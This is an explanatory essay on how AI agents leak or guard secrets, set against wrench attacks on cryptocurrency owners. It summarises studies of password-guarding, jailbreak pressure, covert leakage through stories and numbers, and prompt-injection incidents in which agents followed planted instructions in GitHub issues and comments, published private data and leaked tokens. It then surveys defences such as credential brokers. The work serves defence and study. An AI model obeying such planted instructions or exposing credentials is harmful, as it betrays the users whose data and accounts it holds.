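Suppose half of all owners keep a hidden wallet holding 500,000, and every victim begins by surrendering one wallet. The attacker can't tell from this who has a hidden wallet, because owners with and without one do the same thing. If he keeps up his threats, and nine in ten owners yield as before, he expects to gain 0.5 × 0.9 × 500,000 = 225,000. Even if staying longer costs him another 20,000 in risk, he can expect to profit from it unless fewer than about 4.4 per cent of owners have hidden wallets. Decoys therefore become less convincing as more owners use them, and the people who suffer most are those who have already given up everything.

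Ordekian and colleagues suggest that wallet software could give an attacker a checkable but false proof that the owner has no funds. This might work until attackers heard of it, after which they wouldn't believe a true proof either.

An owner is in a better position if the attackers came for a particular sum they had seen on the ledger, because he can show that it has moved, even though he can't show that he owns nothing else. Attackers with no fixed sum in mind have no obvious point at which to stop.

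### Do these defences deter attackers?

There is no good evidence that split or delayed control deters attackers. Ordekian and colleagues recommend multi-signature wallets, but they did not compare attacks on owners who use them with attacks on owners who don't. Lopp's talks contain no such comparison either. Cases in which attackers left with nothing aren't evidence of deterrence, because the attacks still took place.

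A proper test would be difficult because deterred attackers leave no record and owners rarely tell anybody how they store their keys. And no regulator has required all owners to use multi-signature wallets from a known date, as British Columbia's regulator did with pharmacy safes.

Payment delays may also be a weak deterrent because owners have reason to keep them secret. A bank can advertise its time lock because everyone already knows that it has money, but an owner who announces that he can't pay quickly also reveals that he is rich. Eight of the ten people Ordekian and colleagues interviewed advised keeping a low profile instead. The founder with four vaults withheld his name for fear of kidnappers, so a gang that identified him by other means would not know that he needs a month to pay. Well-known executives risk less by publicising their arrangements, since criminals already know who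 they are.

Attackers who can't tell owners apart have to base their decisions on the average owner. Lopp similarly argues that each successful attack makes owners look like easy targets, so better security is a shared problem. In the earlier model, attacks on prizes of 1 million become unprofitable only when fewer than about 2 per cent of owners can comply in time, so nearly every wealthy owner would have to give up quick access before any of them became safer.

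The people who plan the attacks may also risk little. DL News' *Wrench attacks often carried out by 'cannon fodder' thugs* describes an investigation by the French broadcaster Franceinfo, which found that organisers, often abroad, recruit young people on social media to do the violence. These organisers can tolerate a low success rate because the recruits are the ones who get caught. *La gendarmerie démantèle un réseau d'enlèvements liés aux cryptomonnaies* (Loupia, 2026) reports that in September 2026 French police arrested four people suspected of ordering kidnappings of cryptocurrency owners. Three of them had allegedly run the network from their prison cells.

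## Language models told to keep a secret

Kidnappers use fear or pain to make cryptocurrency owners give up their keys. AI agents also hold keys and passwords, and an attacker can sometimes get them with only a well-written message.

Most agents run on a language model, a program that writes its output one small piece at a time. The model chooses each piece using probabilities it calculates from its context, which is all the text available to it at that moment. The context usually starts with a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's messages and whatever the agent has opened for the user, such as emails, web pages and files. A secret can enter the context through any of these sources. A developer may write a password into the system prompt, a user may mention a phone number, or the agent may open a file of credentials during a task.

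### Instruction and inability

Adding "never reveal the PIN" to a system prompt that contains the PIN makes the model much less likely to reveal it, but the model still computes its answer from text that includes the PIN. The model is like a cashier who knows the safe's combination but has orders to refuse to give it out.

Questioning an agent cannot reveal a PIN that is absent from its context and training data and that it cannot look up, because the PIN does not affect the probability of any answer the agent might give. A single share in Shamir's scheme reveals nothing about the secret for the same reason.

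Developers can use training to make a model follow an instruction more reliably. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) describes training a model to put the system prompt ahead of anything a user writes. In one example, the system prompt contained a secret password, and the user's message was written as an official notice suspending the rules. The ordinary model gave the password, but the specially trained one refused. OpenAI now ranks four sources of instructions, from highest to lowest: its own system messages, the app developer, the user, and the text that tools return. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it doesn't conflict with a higher one. This ranking is a learned habit, however, with no separate mechanism to enforce it.

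### Pressure without pain

Attackers use pressure instead of coercion on AI agents. They may argue that they need the information, pose as an administrator, or plant instructions in an email or web page the agent will read. If the agent follows the planted instructions, the attack is called a prompt injection.

Attackers also have advantages that a bank robber lacks. After a refusal, they can often start a new conversation, where the model has no record of the last one. They can practise on the public version of a model before approaching the agent that holds the secret. The interrogator in Baliga and Ely's paper eventually stops because continuing is a burden to him, but an attacker can send another message with almost no effort.

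### Releasing information only for a password

Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, tested whether models could share information only with users who gave a password. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write 500 scenarios, each with a piece of confidential information and a password. The system prompt told the model to release the information only to a user who gave the password, and never to reveal the password itself. Every scenario had one request with the right password and one without it, because a model can fail either by telling the wrong person or by refusing the right one.

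They then added pressure by wrapping each request in a standard text that denied the password rule and presented the exchange as fiction. The 12 models reacted differently, as the results for four of them show.

| Model | Withheld without password, plain request | Withheld without password, under pressure | Released with password, plain request | Released with password, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
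| Qwen-3 8B | 86% | 12% | 88% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 40% | 95% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 83% | 38% |
| o3 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |

GPT-4o kept every secret under pressure, but it also turned away most users who had the right password. Of the four models in the table, only o3 did well on both measures under pressure, though Gemini 2.5 Pro, another of the 12 models, did too. A different attack, which appended a computer-generated string of text, cut o3's rate of correct release to 64 per cent.

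Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Sam and colleagues found that this reasoning often contained the password even when the answer did not, so a user who can see the reasoning does not need to persuade the model. They suggested having a separate program check passwords, and perhaps giving the model no access to the confidential information.

### Does training help?

Those models date from 2025 or earlier. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained a later one, OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini. A second model wrote messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini break a rule in its instructions, and revised them when they failed. A short program checked each response, and the training rewarded GPT-5-Mini for keeping the rule. In some tasks the instructions said that a password was not confidential, so a model that refused every question about passwords would lose reward.

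After the training, the model kept to the system prompt in 94 per cent of attacks from Tensor Trust, an online game, up from 86 per cent. When the instructions allowed disclosure, the model answered properly about as often as before, so it had not simply learned to refuse.

Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the model. Those who succeeded at the same task split a bounty, usually $510. The attackers could keep revising their messages. The 19 types of task included guarding passwords and PINs, and following unrelated rules such as avoiding certain words.

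| Defence | Tasks in which the attacker succeeded | Average attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 33 |
| GPT-5-Mini after the training | 11.7% | 52 |
| The same, with a copy of the model checking each answer | 7.1% | 43 |

The trained model withstood about two-thirds of the attacks that would have beaten the original, even though people tried harder. But when Guo and colleagues trained another model to attack it, without updating its defences, the attacker's success rate started low and rose with training. A success rate such as 11.7 per cent therefore depends on the attackers as well as the defence.

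### Six thousand emails

In February 2026 a developer invited the public to email an AI agent and try to make it reveal a file of credentials, a contest described in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026). The first person to get the contents would win $1,000 (hackmyclaw, 2026). The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then the most capable model from the AI company Anthropic, and had about 15 lines of instructions for protecting the file. Senders posed as auditors, support staff and the agent itself writing from the future.

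Nobody won, and Willison (2026) gives the final count as 6,000 attempts by 2,000 people. Willison thinks the laboratories' training has made such attacks much harder. If the attempts had been independent and equally skilful, 6,000 failures would suggest a success rate below about 1 in 2,000.

But the attempts were not independent. Posting on Hacker News as cuchoi, Irarrázaval explained that the agent was also told not to send emails without approval. This was "not a technical constraint", but the agent would have had to break a second rule to email the secret. Another commenter thought the defender would probably win because the agent saw many emails at once. Clumsy attempts could then have put it on guard against better ones. After about 500 emails, the agent wrote in its memory that this was probably a security exercise. An agent handling ordinary mail would have no such warning. Most senders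 also tried only once, and Irarrázaval considers someone who builds trust over 20 exchanges more dangerous than someone who sends 20 variations.

Willison still advises against using an agent where a successful prompt injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated method might get through. An experiment on the same model supports this advice. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave a personal assistant a file containing a nine-digit US Social Security number. About 350 direct requests failed to get the number from either Opus 4.6 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

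They then trained another model to write an instruction that would make the assistant encode the number in an innocent-looking feature of its reply. Combined with a follow-up message, this instruction recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 trials with Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini. The assistant's instructions differed from those of the agent in the contest, so the same attack might not have won there. Still, the experiment shows that thousands of failed emails written by people are little evidence that an agent can resist an attack optimised by a computer.

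### How attempts add up

The number of attempts matters more in some settings than in others. In Anthropic's own tests of Opus 4.6 against prompt injection, reported by VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model controlled a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and 78.6 per cent of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the success rate by the 200th attempt to 57.1 per cent.

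If each attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, attackers would have reached a 78.6 per cent success rate after about eight attempts (1 − 0.822⁸ = 0.79). They needed up to 200, so some targets probably failed quickly while others withstood nearly every attempt. A low average success rate can therefore hide a few cases in which repeated attempts almost always work.

Later models have done better. According to The Decoder, attackers failed in all 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic used to test Claude Opus 5. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers' success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent for Opus 5. At that rate, an attacker who could make 15 attempts on each of 1,000 similar targets would still expect about 20 successes. OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be completely solved.

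### What persuasion changes

More insistent requests do not consistently get more personal information out of a language model. For *PrivDrift*, Maldonado Romero (2026) built 1,000 conversations in which a user mentioned a phone number, email address, credit card number or Social Security number at the start. After up to six exchanges on unrelated subjects, the final message asked for that detail plainly, with a reason such as filling in a form, or urgently.

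Each of three models was tested on all three versions of every conversation. DeepSeek-R1 revealed the detail in at least one version of 38.7 per cent of conversations, GPT-OSS-120B in 47.7 per cent and Qwen3-VL-235B in 54.6 per cent. The rates for each version alone were lower.

| Model | Plain request | Request with a reason | Urgent request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.3% | 40.5% | 32.9% |
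| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.1% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 38.7% | 33.3% | 40.6% |

Urgency made GPT-OSS less likely to disclose the secret and Qwen slightly more likely. Maldonado Romero suggests that urgent wording may trigger refusals in GPT-OSS. These differences are too consistent to be chance, but they are small. The association between persuasion and disclosure was about 0.07 in each model on Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The type of secret was much more strongly associated with disclosure, at 0.59 to 0.77. The models gave out Social Security and credit card numbers no more than 6 per cent of the time, but phone numbers 46 to 71 per cent of the time and email addresses 57 to 81 per cent.

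The headline rates probably exaggerate the danger. Maldonado Romero describes no instruction to keep the details private, and the final message could have come from the user who supplied them. Reminding someone of their own phone number is often helpful. Still, the test shows that changing the subject does not reliably protect the details, and that how readily these models disclose a number depends heavily on what it looks like.

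### Stories written around a secret word

In all the leaks so far, a model gave out a secret in response to a request or a planted instruction. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) tested whether models also leak secrets without being prompted to. A model was given a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", told not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story on any subject. A second copy of the model then read two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one written with a given word. Random guessing would be right half the time.

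The secret word never appeared in a story, but five of the seven models gave it away more often than chance. When the secret was "violin", one story described a slender stringed instrument, and its heroine found a bow and played. In a harder test, the reader had up to 20 guesses to name the exact word.

| Model | Right story picked, writer told not to reveal the word | Right story picked, writer told to avoid related themes | Exact word named, writer told not to reveal it |
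|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 27% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 47% | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 26% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% | 1 of 30 |

When Holtzman and West told models to avoid every theme connected with the word, most readers did much worse than chance, as the middle column shows. Told to hide "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off too fast, so the reader thought the other story fitted "patience" better. With GPT-5.4, the reader was wrong 91 per cent of the time, so anyone who knew to reverse the answers would be right 91 per cent of the time. However, readers named the word outright in only 2 of 210 trials under the stronger instruction, compared with 45 before.

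Telling the models to keep quiet also helped somewhat. Without that instruction, readers picked the right story at least 97 per cent of the time for four of the five models in the main analysis. The instruction made no difference for the fifth, Opus 4.6.

The significance tests overstate the certainty of the results because they treat each model's 420 judgements as independent, although the judgements came from only 15 stories, paired in every combination. The results for Gemini and GPT-5.4 in the first column, just below 50 per cent, might reflect a few odd stories. The main pattern is more secure because it appeared again with two other lists of words, though it was weaker with nouns chosen at random, where the four models that leaked most scored between 60 and 70 per cent.

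### When stories and jokes stop leaking

Holtzman and West showed every pair of stories in both orders, so a reader that always chose the first story would score exactly 50 per cent and could not do well by luck. This mattered because DeepSeek picked the first story 76 per cent of the time when it saw the pairs in only one order.

Short jokes brought the scores back to chance, between 46 and 55 per cent. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words, so the joke gave no clue to the word. In some models, long jokes leaked the secret about as much as stories did. Five-paragraph essays leaked it clearly only in Llama 4, where the secret influenced the choice of topic. Secrets apparently leak most when the task leaves the model many choices.

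Giving the model something else to focus on also helped in most cases. When the prompt told Llama 4 to focus on a decoy word, readers detected the real secret 51 per cent of the time and the decoy 71 per cent. But hiding a single word in a short story is an artificial test, and business documents usually leave a writer less freedom.

### Numbers recovered from harmless answers

In a similar experiment, Fairoze and colleagues gave eight commercial models a random number in the system prompt and told them to keep it private. The models refused all 160 direct requests. The researchers then sent harmless requests unrelated to the secret and trained a small program, called a decoder, to guess the number from the answers.

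For two-digit secrets, the decoder recovered every number in the test from Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four digits, it recovered the whole number 82 per cent of the time from Opus and 44 per cent from Gemini. A random guess would be right once in 10,000 tries. For eight digits, it got 41 per cent of the individual digits right with Gemini, compared with 10 per cent by chance. These are the best results from many combinations of requests and decoders, so they show what a well-prepared attacker could achieve rather than how much a typical answer leaks.

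The likely cause is that a model avoids the number it must protect. Suppose a person promises never to say "seven" and then names 50 digits, choosing at random among the rest. Someone choosing from all ten digits would miss seven only about once in 200 times (0.9⁵⁰), so a listener who notices its absence has good reason to be suspicious. Models that avoided the protected number more tended to leak more, but this pattern comes mainly from the difference between leaky and resistant models.

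Fairoze and colleagues ran several checks:

- They retrained the decoders with the secrets shuffled, so that answers no longer matched the right numbers. The decoders then did no better than chance, so the training procedure had not created the signal.
- They put other numbers of the same length in the context. The decoders recovered the protected number from Gemini more than half the time, but the unprotected ones only at about the chance rate of 1 per cent.
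- They moved a two-digit secret from an explicit "secret code" line to a memory file cluttered with other numbers. Recovery fell from 38 to 3 per cent with Opus and from 49 to 1 per cent with GPT-5.4, but stayed at about 60 per cent with Gemini.

Two models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, never leaked above chance when the secret had four or more digits. Open-ended writing revealed almost nothing about two-digit secrets, but stories did leak secret words, and secret numbers leaked when models produced other numbers. The danger therefore seems greatest when a task calls for choices of the same kind as the secret.

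Decoding the secret requires knowing its length and which model it came from. Fairoze and colleagues did not test free-text secrets such as passphrases, which have far more possible values.

### Stronger instructions and stronger models

Opus 4.6 leaked more when the instruction to keep the secret was longer and sterner. The decoder read 43 per cent of digits correctly under the standard instruction, 64 per cent under a long formal policy, and only 5 per cent under a single casual line. GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under every wording. The researchers had trained the decoder only on the standard instruction, so the low figure for the casual line may partly reflect a poor fit between the decoder and the new wording, but a poor fit cannot easily explain why the formal policy leaked more.

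More capable models also seem to leak more in this way. In the story test, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) showed no leakage, but with a 70-billion-parameter model, readers picked the right story 84 per cent of the time. Fairoze and colleagues followed one model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, through its training. When the secret was a two-digit number, the decoder's remaining uncertainty fell from the equivalent of choosing among seven or eight numbers at the first stage to two or three at the last. Both papers suggest that better attention to instructions makes a model more sensitive to the secret.

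Using a weaker model does not solve the problem, because weak models fail more crudely. In the password test, Qwen-3 4B stated the password in 36 per cent of plain requests that did not include it. Training has clearly reduced such open disclosures, but there is no comparable evidence that it reduces involuntary leaks. Neither study of those leaks tested Opus 5 or later models, which may behave differently.

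A reliable defence would have to make each possible answer from a model equally likely whatever the secret was. Fairoze and colleagues think training might approximate this for a PIN, which has a limited number of possible values, but see no clear way to do it for ordinary text. Keeping the secret out of the context achieves this exactly, provided the agent cannot fetch the secret either. Irarrázaval's agent could open the file of credentials, so a successful attack could have made it read the file into its context.

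An agent can sometimes use a password without reading it, because a separate program can enter the password for it. A calendar or a medical record is harder to keep out of the agent's context when its task is to answer questions about that information.

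## AI agents that use credentials they never see

A credential broker is a separate program that holds credentials and uses them for an agent without showing them to it. Many agents still hold their credentials themselves. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites a count of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to other services. Of these, 88 per cent need credentials, and 53 per cent rely on fixed keys or personal access tokens. These are usually bearer tokens, which work for whoever possesses them, so a thief who copies one can use it without the agent.

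### Three leaks

GitHub is a website where developers keep code in public and private repositories. Anyone can post a bug report, known as an issue, on a public repository. In *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the security firm Invariant Labs describes using an issue to attack its own test account. The account's owner asked an AI agent to look at the open issues in a public repository. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and reached GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to other services. One issue contained planted instructions, and the agent followed them. It read the owner's private repositories and published what it found, including a salary and a plan to move to South America.

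No key leaked in this demonstration. The agent used its credential as GitHub allowed, and the credential covered the private repositories as well as the public one. Claude's desktop app asks the user to confirm each step by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow". Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, traces the leak of private data to a combination of access to that data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. GitHub (2025) later began scanning for credentials in the data that agents send to and from public repositories. This can catch a key, but it isn't designed to detect other private information, such as a salary.

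In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed Comment and Control, an attack that made AI agents leak credentials. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University hijacked agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub by planting instructions in text that outsiders can post. The agents then published access tokens and API keys, which programs use as passwords with one another. All three companies confirmed the findings.

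The developers had put secrets in the same environment where the agent read strangers' text and ran commands. This is still common. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents* (November 2026) notes that agents in automated software pipelines often have tokens and secrets in their environment. Anthropic responded to Guan by blocking one command, and Google added warnings to its agent's instructions. GitHub called the problem a known limitation of its design. Guan's disclosure, reposted in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), recommends treating agents like new employees, on a "need-to-know, least privilege" basis. An agent that summarises bug reports, for example, doesn't need a token that can change the code.

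Fendley, Liu and colleagues then built a program to search for the same weakness and found 4,174 automated GitHub workflows that an outsider could hijack (*Comment and Control*, 2026). In each, an outsider's text reached the agent's prompt, credentials were accessible while the agent ran, and the agent could obtain and disclose them. A developer can prevent this kind of theft by removing any one of these conditions.

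Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* reports that on 26 August 2025, attackers compromised Nx, a software build tool installed about six million times a week. They exploited a flaw in a script that checked the titles of proposed code changes to steal the token that published Nx on npm, a public library of software packages. They then put out malicious versions for four hours. The Nx team had stored a token that worked from anywhere and had let anyone with access to the repository reach it.

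The malicious versions searched users' computers for credentials and posted them publicly. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack inside the credential leak* (2025) counts 2,349 distinct secrets, about half of them still valid at the time. The malware also prompted any AI tools on the victims' computers to list sensitive files. It tried this on 366 computers, but only 95 produced the list, and many of the tools refused. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files the AI tools helped find. The refusals made little difference to the victims because the malware could read the most valuable tokens without the tools' help.

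### One request through a broker

A broker removes the second of Fendley and colleagues' conditions, since the agent's environment no longer contains the key. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe a prototype that handles a request as follows:

1. The agent's program opens a session. The broker asks the operating system which program is calling, so another program can't simply claim to be this one.
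2. The agent asks for a narrow permission, such as sending one type of request to one address at api.example.com. It names the key it needs but never receives it.
3. The broker compares this with its policy and grants it, refuses it or asks for further approval. If it grants the permission, the agent gets a handle, a reference that works only in that session and soon expires.
4. The agent sends the handle back with the content of its request. A serial number, a random number and a time stamp prevent anyone from recording the message and sending it again.
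5. The broker checks that the handle is valid and has uses left, then checks the destination, size and form of the request. If any check fails, it refuses before using the key.
6. The broker adds the key, sends the request, removes any credentials from the reply and passes the rest to the agent. It also records the action in a log that reveals later tampering.

The destination check matters because whoever receives the request also receives the key. Without this check, a hijacked agent could have the broker send the key to the attacker's server. The form check stops the agent from adding fields that the permission did not cover.

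The broker is stricter with SSH, a protocol for running commands on a remote computer. The broker confirms the remote computer's identity, checks that the command matches an approved pattern, and then runs the command itself. In one example, the agent may supply at most three arguments and gets back at most 2,048 bytes of output.

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two set-ups that gave the agent its credentials directly.

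| Outcome | Credentials given to the agent | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent revealed a web service's key | 100% | 0% |
| Agent revealed an SSH key | 0% | 0% |
| Agent used a credential beyond its permission | 0% | 0% |
| Agent completed a legitimate task | 100% | 100% |

CapSeal did better on only one of these measures. Nobody managed to misuse a credential in any of the set-ups, so the test can't show whether the broker prevents misuse. The published margins of error imply about 100 trials for each result, so the true misuse rate could be as high as 3.7 per cent. The 100 per cent leak rate probably overstates the danger to a well-trained agent, because the test used fixed prompts and scripts. Irarrázaval's agent, for example, had access to a file of credentials and withstood 6,000 hostile emails.

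The broker added 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command and 0.149 milliseconds to a typical web request, which took 0.160 milliseconds without it. These tests ran on local servers, so a broker elsewhere on a network would take longer. The delay would still be hard to notice, since a model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, according to *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026).

Maiti describes a similar broker for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. An audit had found 12 API keys in one agent's startup file, and another agent's credentials in a file that any program on the machine could read. In the new design, each agent runs beside a separate container that holds the keys and adds them to requests. Someone who hijacks an agent can send requests to this container but can't read the keys.

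Some commercial products use the word "broker" for something different. 1Password sells a Credential Broker that checks who is asking and then delivers the credential. This can limit who gets a credential and for how long, but an agent that receives one can leak it.

### A vault that passed its own test

Corvic AI sells a vault that works on the same principle as CapSeal. The agent names a connector, such as the one for GitHub, and the vault adds the credential to requests bound for that service. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, all at Corvic, tested the vault on 27 September 2026 and describe the test in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026). They wrote down the expected results of 16 probes, then ran the probes from inside the environment where an agent's code would run.

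One probe's authenticated call to GitHub succeeded although the calling program held no credential. Others searched for keys in the program's settings and in 12 usual file locations, and found none. They also sent requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, which would have revealed any credential sent to the wrong place, but no credentials appeared in the replies. All 16 probes gave the expected result. The successful GitHub call matters because an environment with no internet connection would also have passed the leak tests.

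A second connector, for a Federal Reserve economic data service, leaked no secret but did not work. The vault put the key in the request's header, while the service expected it in the web address, so the service rejected the request. A developer in a hurry might then paste the key into the agent's prompt, which would undo the protection, much as pharmacists undo a time delay by leaving the safe open.

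The vendor's sixteen probes can show that the mechanism works, but not how often it would fail. Kenney and colleagues acknowledge this and list what they left out, including web redirects and a standard set of prompt-injection attacks. The probes were fixed checks of the environment around the model, and no attacker tried to outwit the model itself.

### Keys that never leave the hardware

In CapSeal and the Corvic vault, the outside service still accepts an ordinary key, so anyone who breaks into the store can copy the key and use it elsewhere. Ganesan's proposal, published in November 2026, would replace that key with a private key that a secure chip creates and never releases. The idea comes from passkeys, which let people log in with a key held on their phone or computer.

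In the proposal, an agent has a different key for each service. A person uses their own passkey to sign a mandate, which lists the services and actions the agent may use, when the permission expires, and which actions need fresh approval. For each request the agent makes, a separate program called the authenticator checks the mandate and has the chip sign the request. The software that launches the agent and manages its connections supplies the request's destination from the live connection, so a hijacked agent can't misstate it. Before a risky action, such as publishing software, the authenticator sends a summary to the person's phone for approval. The approval works only once and only for that action.

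| | CapSeal | Corvic's vault | Agent Authenticator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent handles | A handle tied to its session | The name of a connector | A short-lived token tied to a hardware key |
| Can an intruder copy the stored credential? | Yes, with full control of the computer | Not tested | No, but he may be able to use it there |
| Evidence | Scripted tests of a prototype | 16 probes of a working product | A design without a full implementation |

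Ganesan judges that the design would have blocked three of five real or demonstrated attacks, including Nx and Comment and Control, and contained the other two. The prediction about Nx looks optimistic because the malware took whatever credentials developers had on their computers. Hardware keys for agents would not have protected the developers' own tokens unless the developers had replaced those with hardware keys too.

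The chip also can't identify which program on an ordinary desktop computer sent a signing request. The authenticator has to check this in software, and someone with administrator privileges can defeat the check.

### What AI developers document

OpenAI and Anthropic now describe ways of keeping credentials away from their agents. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex, its coding agent, can use secrets only during setup. Codex removes them before the agent starts work, and the agent has no internet access by default. This arrangement suits a task that needs a password only to download components, but an agent that has to log in later needs a broker to handle the credentials.

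Customers who build their own systems must provide more of the protection themselves. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can access any credentials in its environment, and recommends isolated machines that can reach only approved destinations.

Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* criticises an older design in which the agent and its code ran next to the user's credentials. Anthropic's Managed Agents service runs the program that calls the model separately from the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent's code runs. Pluto Security's *Securing Claude Managed Agents* describes a vault and a proxy that keep credentials out of the sandbox, and calls this the service's strongest security property. It also reports that the sandbox has unrestricted internet access by default, so a hijacked agent might still send out the data it was working on. Anthropic's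 *New in Claude Managed Agents* announces an option to run the sandbox with other providers, one of which adds credentials in its firewall.

A customer can't assume that every agent from the same company has these protections. Anthropic's code-review agent was one of the three that leaked keys in Comment and Control.

### The confused deputy

An agent that can't reveal a key can still be induced to use it. Norm Hardy described the general problem in a 1988 article, *The Confused Deputy*. In the case he described, a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run, had permission to write to a system directory that held both its usage statistics and the company's billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file, which he or she had no right to change. The compiler did have that right, so it overwrote the records.

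The compiler got its authority from the company and its instructions from the user, and nothing connected the two. Hardy proposed attaching permission to the request, so that a user who named a file would also have to supply the right to write to it. A credential broker does only part of this. CapSeal ties a permission to the agent's session. If a stranger's email leads the agent to make a request that its permission covers, the broker receives a request with the same agent, handle and form as one made for the user.

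Kenney and colleagues used their own judgement to rate eight threats before and after adding a vault, on a scale where 25 is worst. The rating for secrets pasted into prompts fell from 25 to 4, but prompt injection fell only from 25 to 12, and excessive permissions from 20 to 15. In the GitHub demonstration, a broker with permission to read every repository would have fetched the private files just as the agent did.

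Suppose a company has an agent that pays its invoices, and a broker holds the bank credential. An attacker sends an invoice with hidden instructions to pay 9,000 to a new account. If the agent follows the instructions and its permission covers all payments, the broker will pay. The company can respond by narrowing the permission, making it expire sooner, delaying payments or asking a person to approve them.

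### Narrow permissions and short lives

The company could limit the agent to suppliers on an approved list, with at most 500 per payment and ten payments a day. The broker would then refuse the 9,000 payment. A dishonest supplier on the list could still trick the agent into paying false invoices, but would get no more than 5,000 a day.

In the earlier model of the decision to attack, such limits lower the prize, V. A smaller prize deters a robber whose attack costs 20,000, but someone who sends planted instructions may spend almost nothing. Even if the agent follows those instructions one time in fifty, an attempt on a prize of 5,000 yields 100 on average (0.02 × 5,000). The limits therefore cap the loss more reliably than they prevent attacks.

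Someone other than the agent also has to keep the list up to date, since a hijacker would start by having the agent add a new supplier. Invariant Labs suggests a simpler rule for GitHub, limiting an agent to one repository per session. This would have stopped the leak Invariant demonstrated, but it would also stop an agent from comparing two repositories when the user had a good reason to ask. The 9/11 Commission raised the same problem with need-to-know rules, which require whoever sets the limit to predict what the work will need.

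Short expiry helps most after a theft. In the Nx case, Wiz found that almost 90 per cent of the leaked GitHub tokens were still valid more than 24 hours after GitHub had removed the repositories that exposed them. The share fell to roughly 5 per cent only when GitHub revoked tokens in bulk, a day or two later. In the meantime, on 28 August, the attackers made thousands of private repositories public using stolen tokens, which would already have expired if they had lasted only an hour.

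Expiry does little to protect against the false invoice, because the agent acts within seconds of reading it, while its permission is still valid. If a company makes each permission expire after five minutes, it has to renew them automatically for as long as the agent is working, and the renewals continue even if someone has hijacked the agent.

### Delays without a captive

A bank or broker could hold each payment for a day and let staff cancel it. Unlike in a kidnapping, nobody would be held at gunpoint during the delay. But a robber who waits for a time lock risks discovery every minute, whereas an attacker who has sent an email risks nothing by waiting for the result.

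The delay therefore helps only if somebody checks the payments while they wait. If staff have a one-in-five chance of noticing a bad payment in each hour it waits, they will catch 59 per cent of bad payments with a four-hour delay (1 − 0.8⁴) and more than 99 per cent with a 24-hour delay.

The malicious Nx versions were available for four hours before npm removed them. A company that waited a day before installing new versions would have avoided them, but waiting only works if somebody else finds the problem in that time. Community members raised the alarm, and the Nx team noticed that the packages lacked the usual signature showing where they had come from. If every user waited, fewer would be in a position to notice a problem, though the missing signature could still be found.

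Delays work much less well for reading. An agent that had to wait a day to open each file would be useless, and once it has published a private file, cancelling the request doesn't make the file secret again. A company can let the agent read freely and delay only what it sends, but this also delays legitimate messages.

### Asking a person

Nx now requires a person to approve each release. This works because releases are rare and someone on the team knows whether one is due. An agent may need approval far more often. At 30 seconds each, 200 requests a day would take someone an hour and 40 minutes, and most people would start approving them without reading long before the end. Ganesan lists this approval fatigue among the design's limitations and says that only user studies can show how carefully people read such requests.

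The company could ask two or three people to approve each payment. The table uses invented figures, in which a reviewer who gets five requests a day spots 90 per cent of the bad ones and a reviewer who gets 200 a day spots 20 per cent.

| Reviewers who must all approve | Bad requests that get through at 5 a day | Bad requests that get through at 200 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 80% |
| 2 | 1% | 64% |
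| 3 | 0.1% | 51% |

On these figures, one attentive reviewer gives more protection than three tired ones. The figures also depend on the reviewers deciding independently. If the second person approves whatever the first has approved, adding that person spreads the blame but gives no extra protection.

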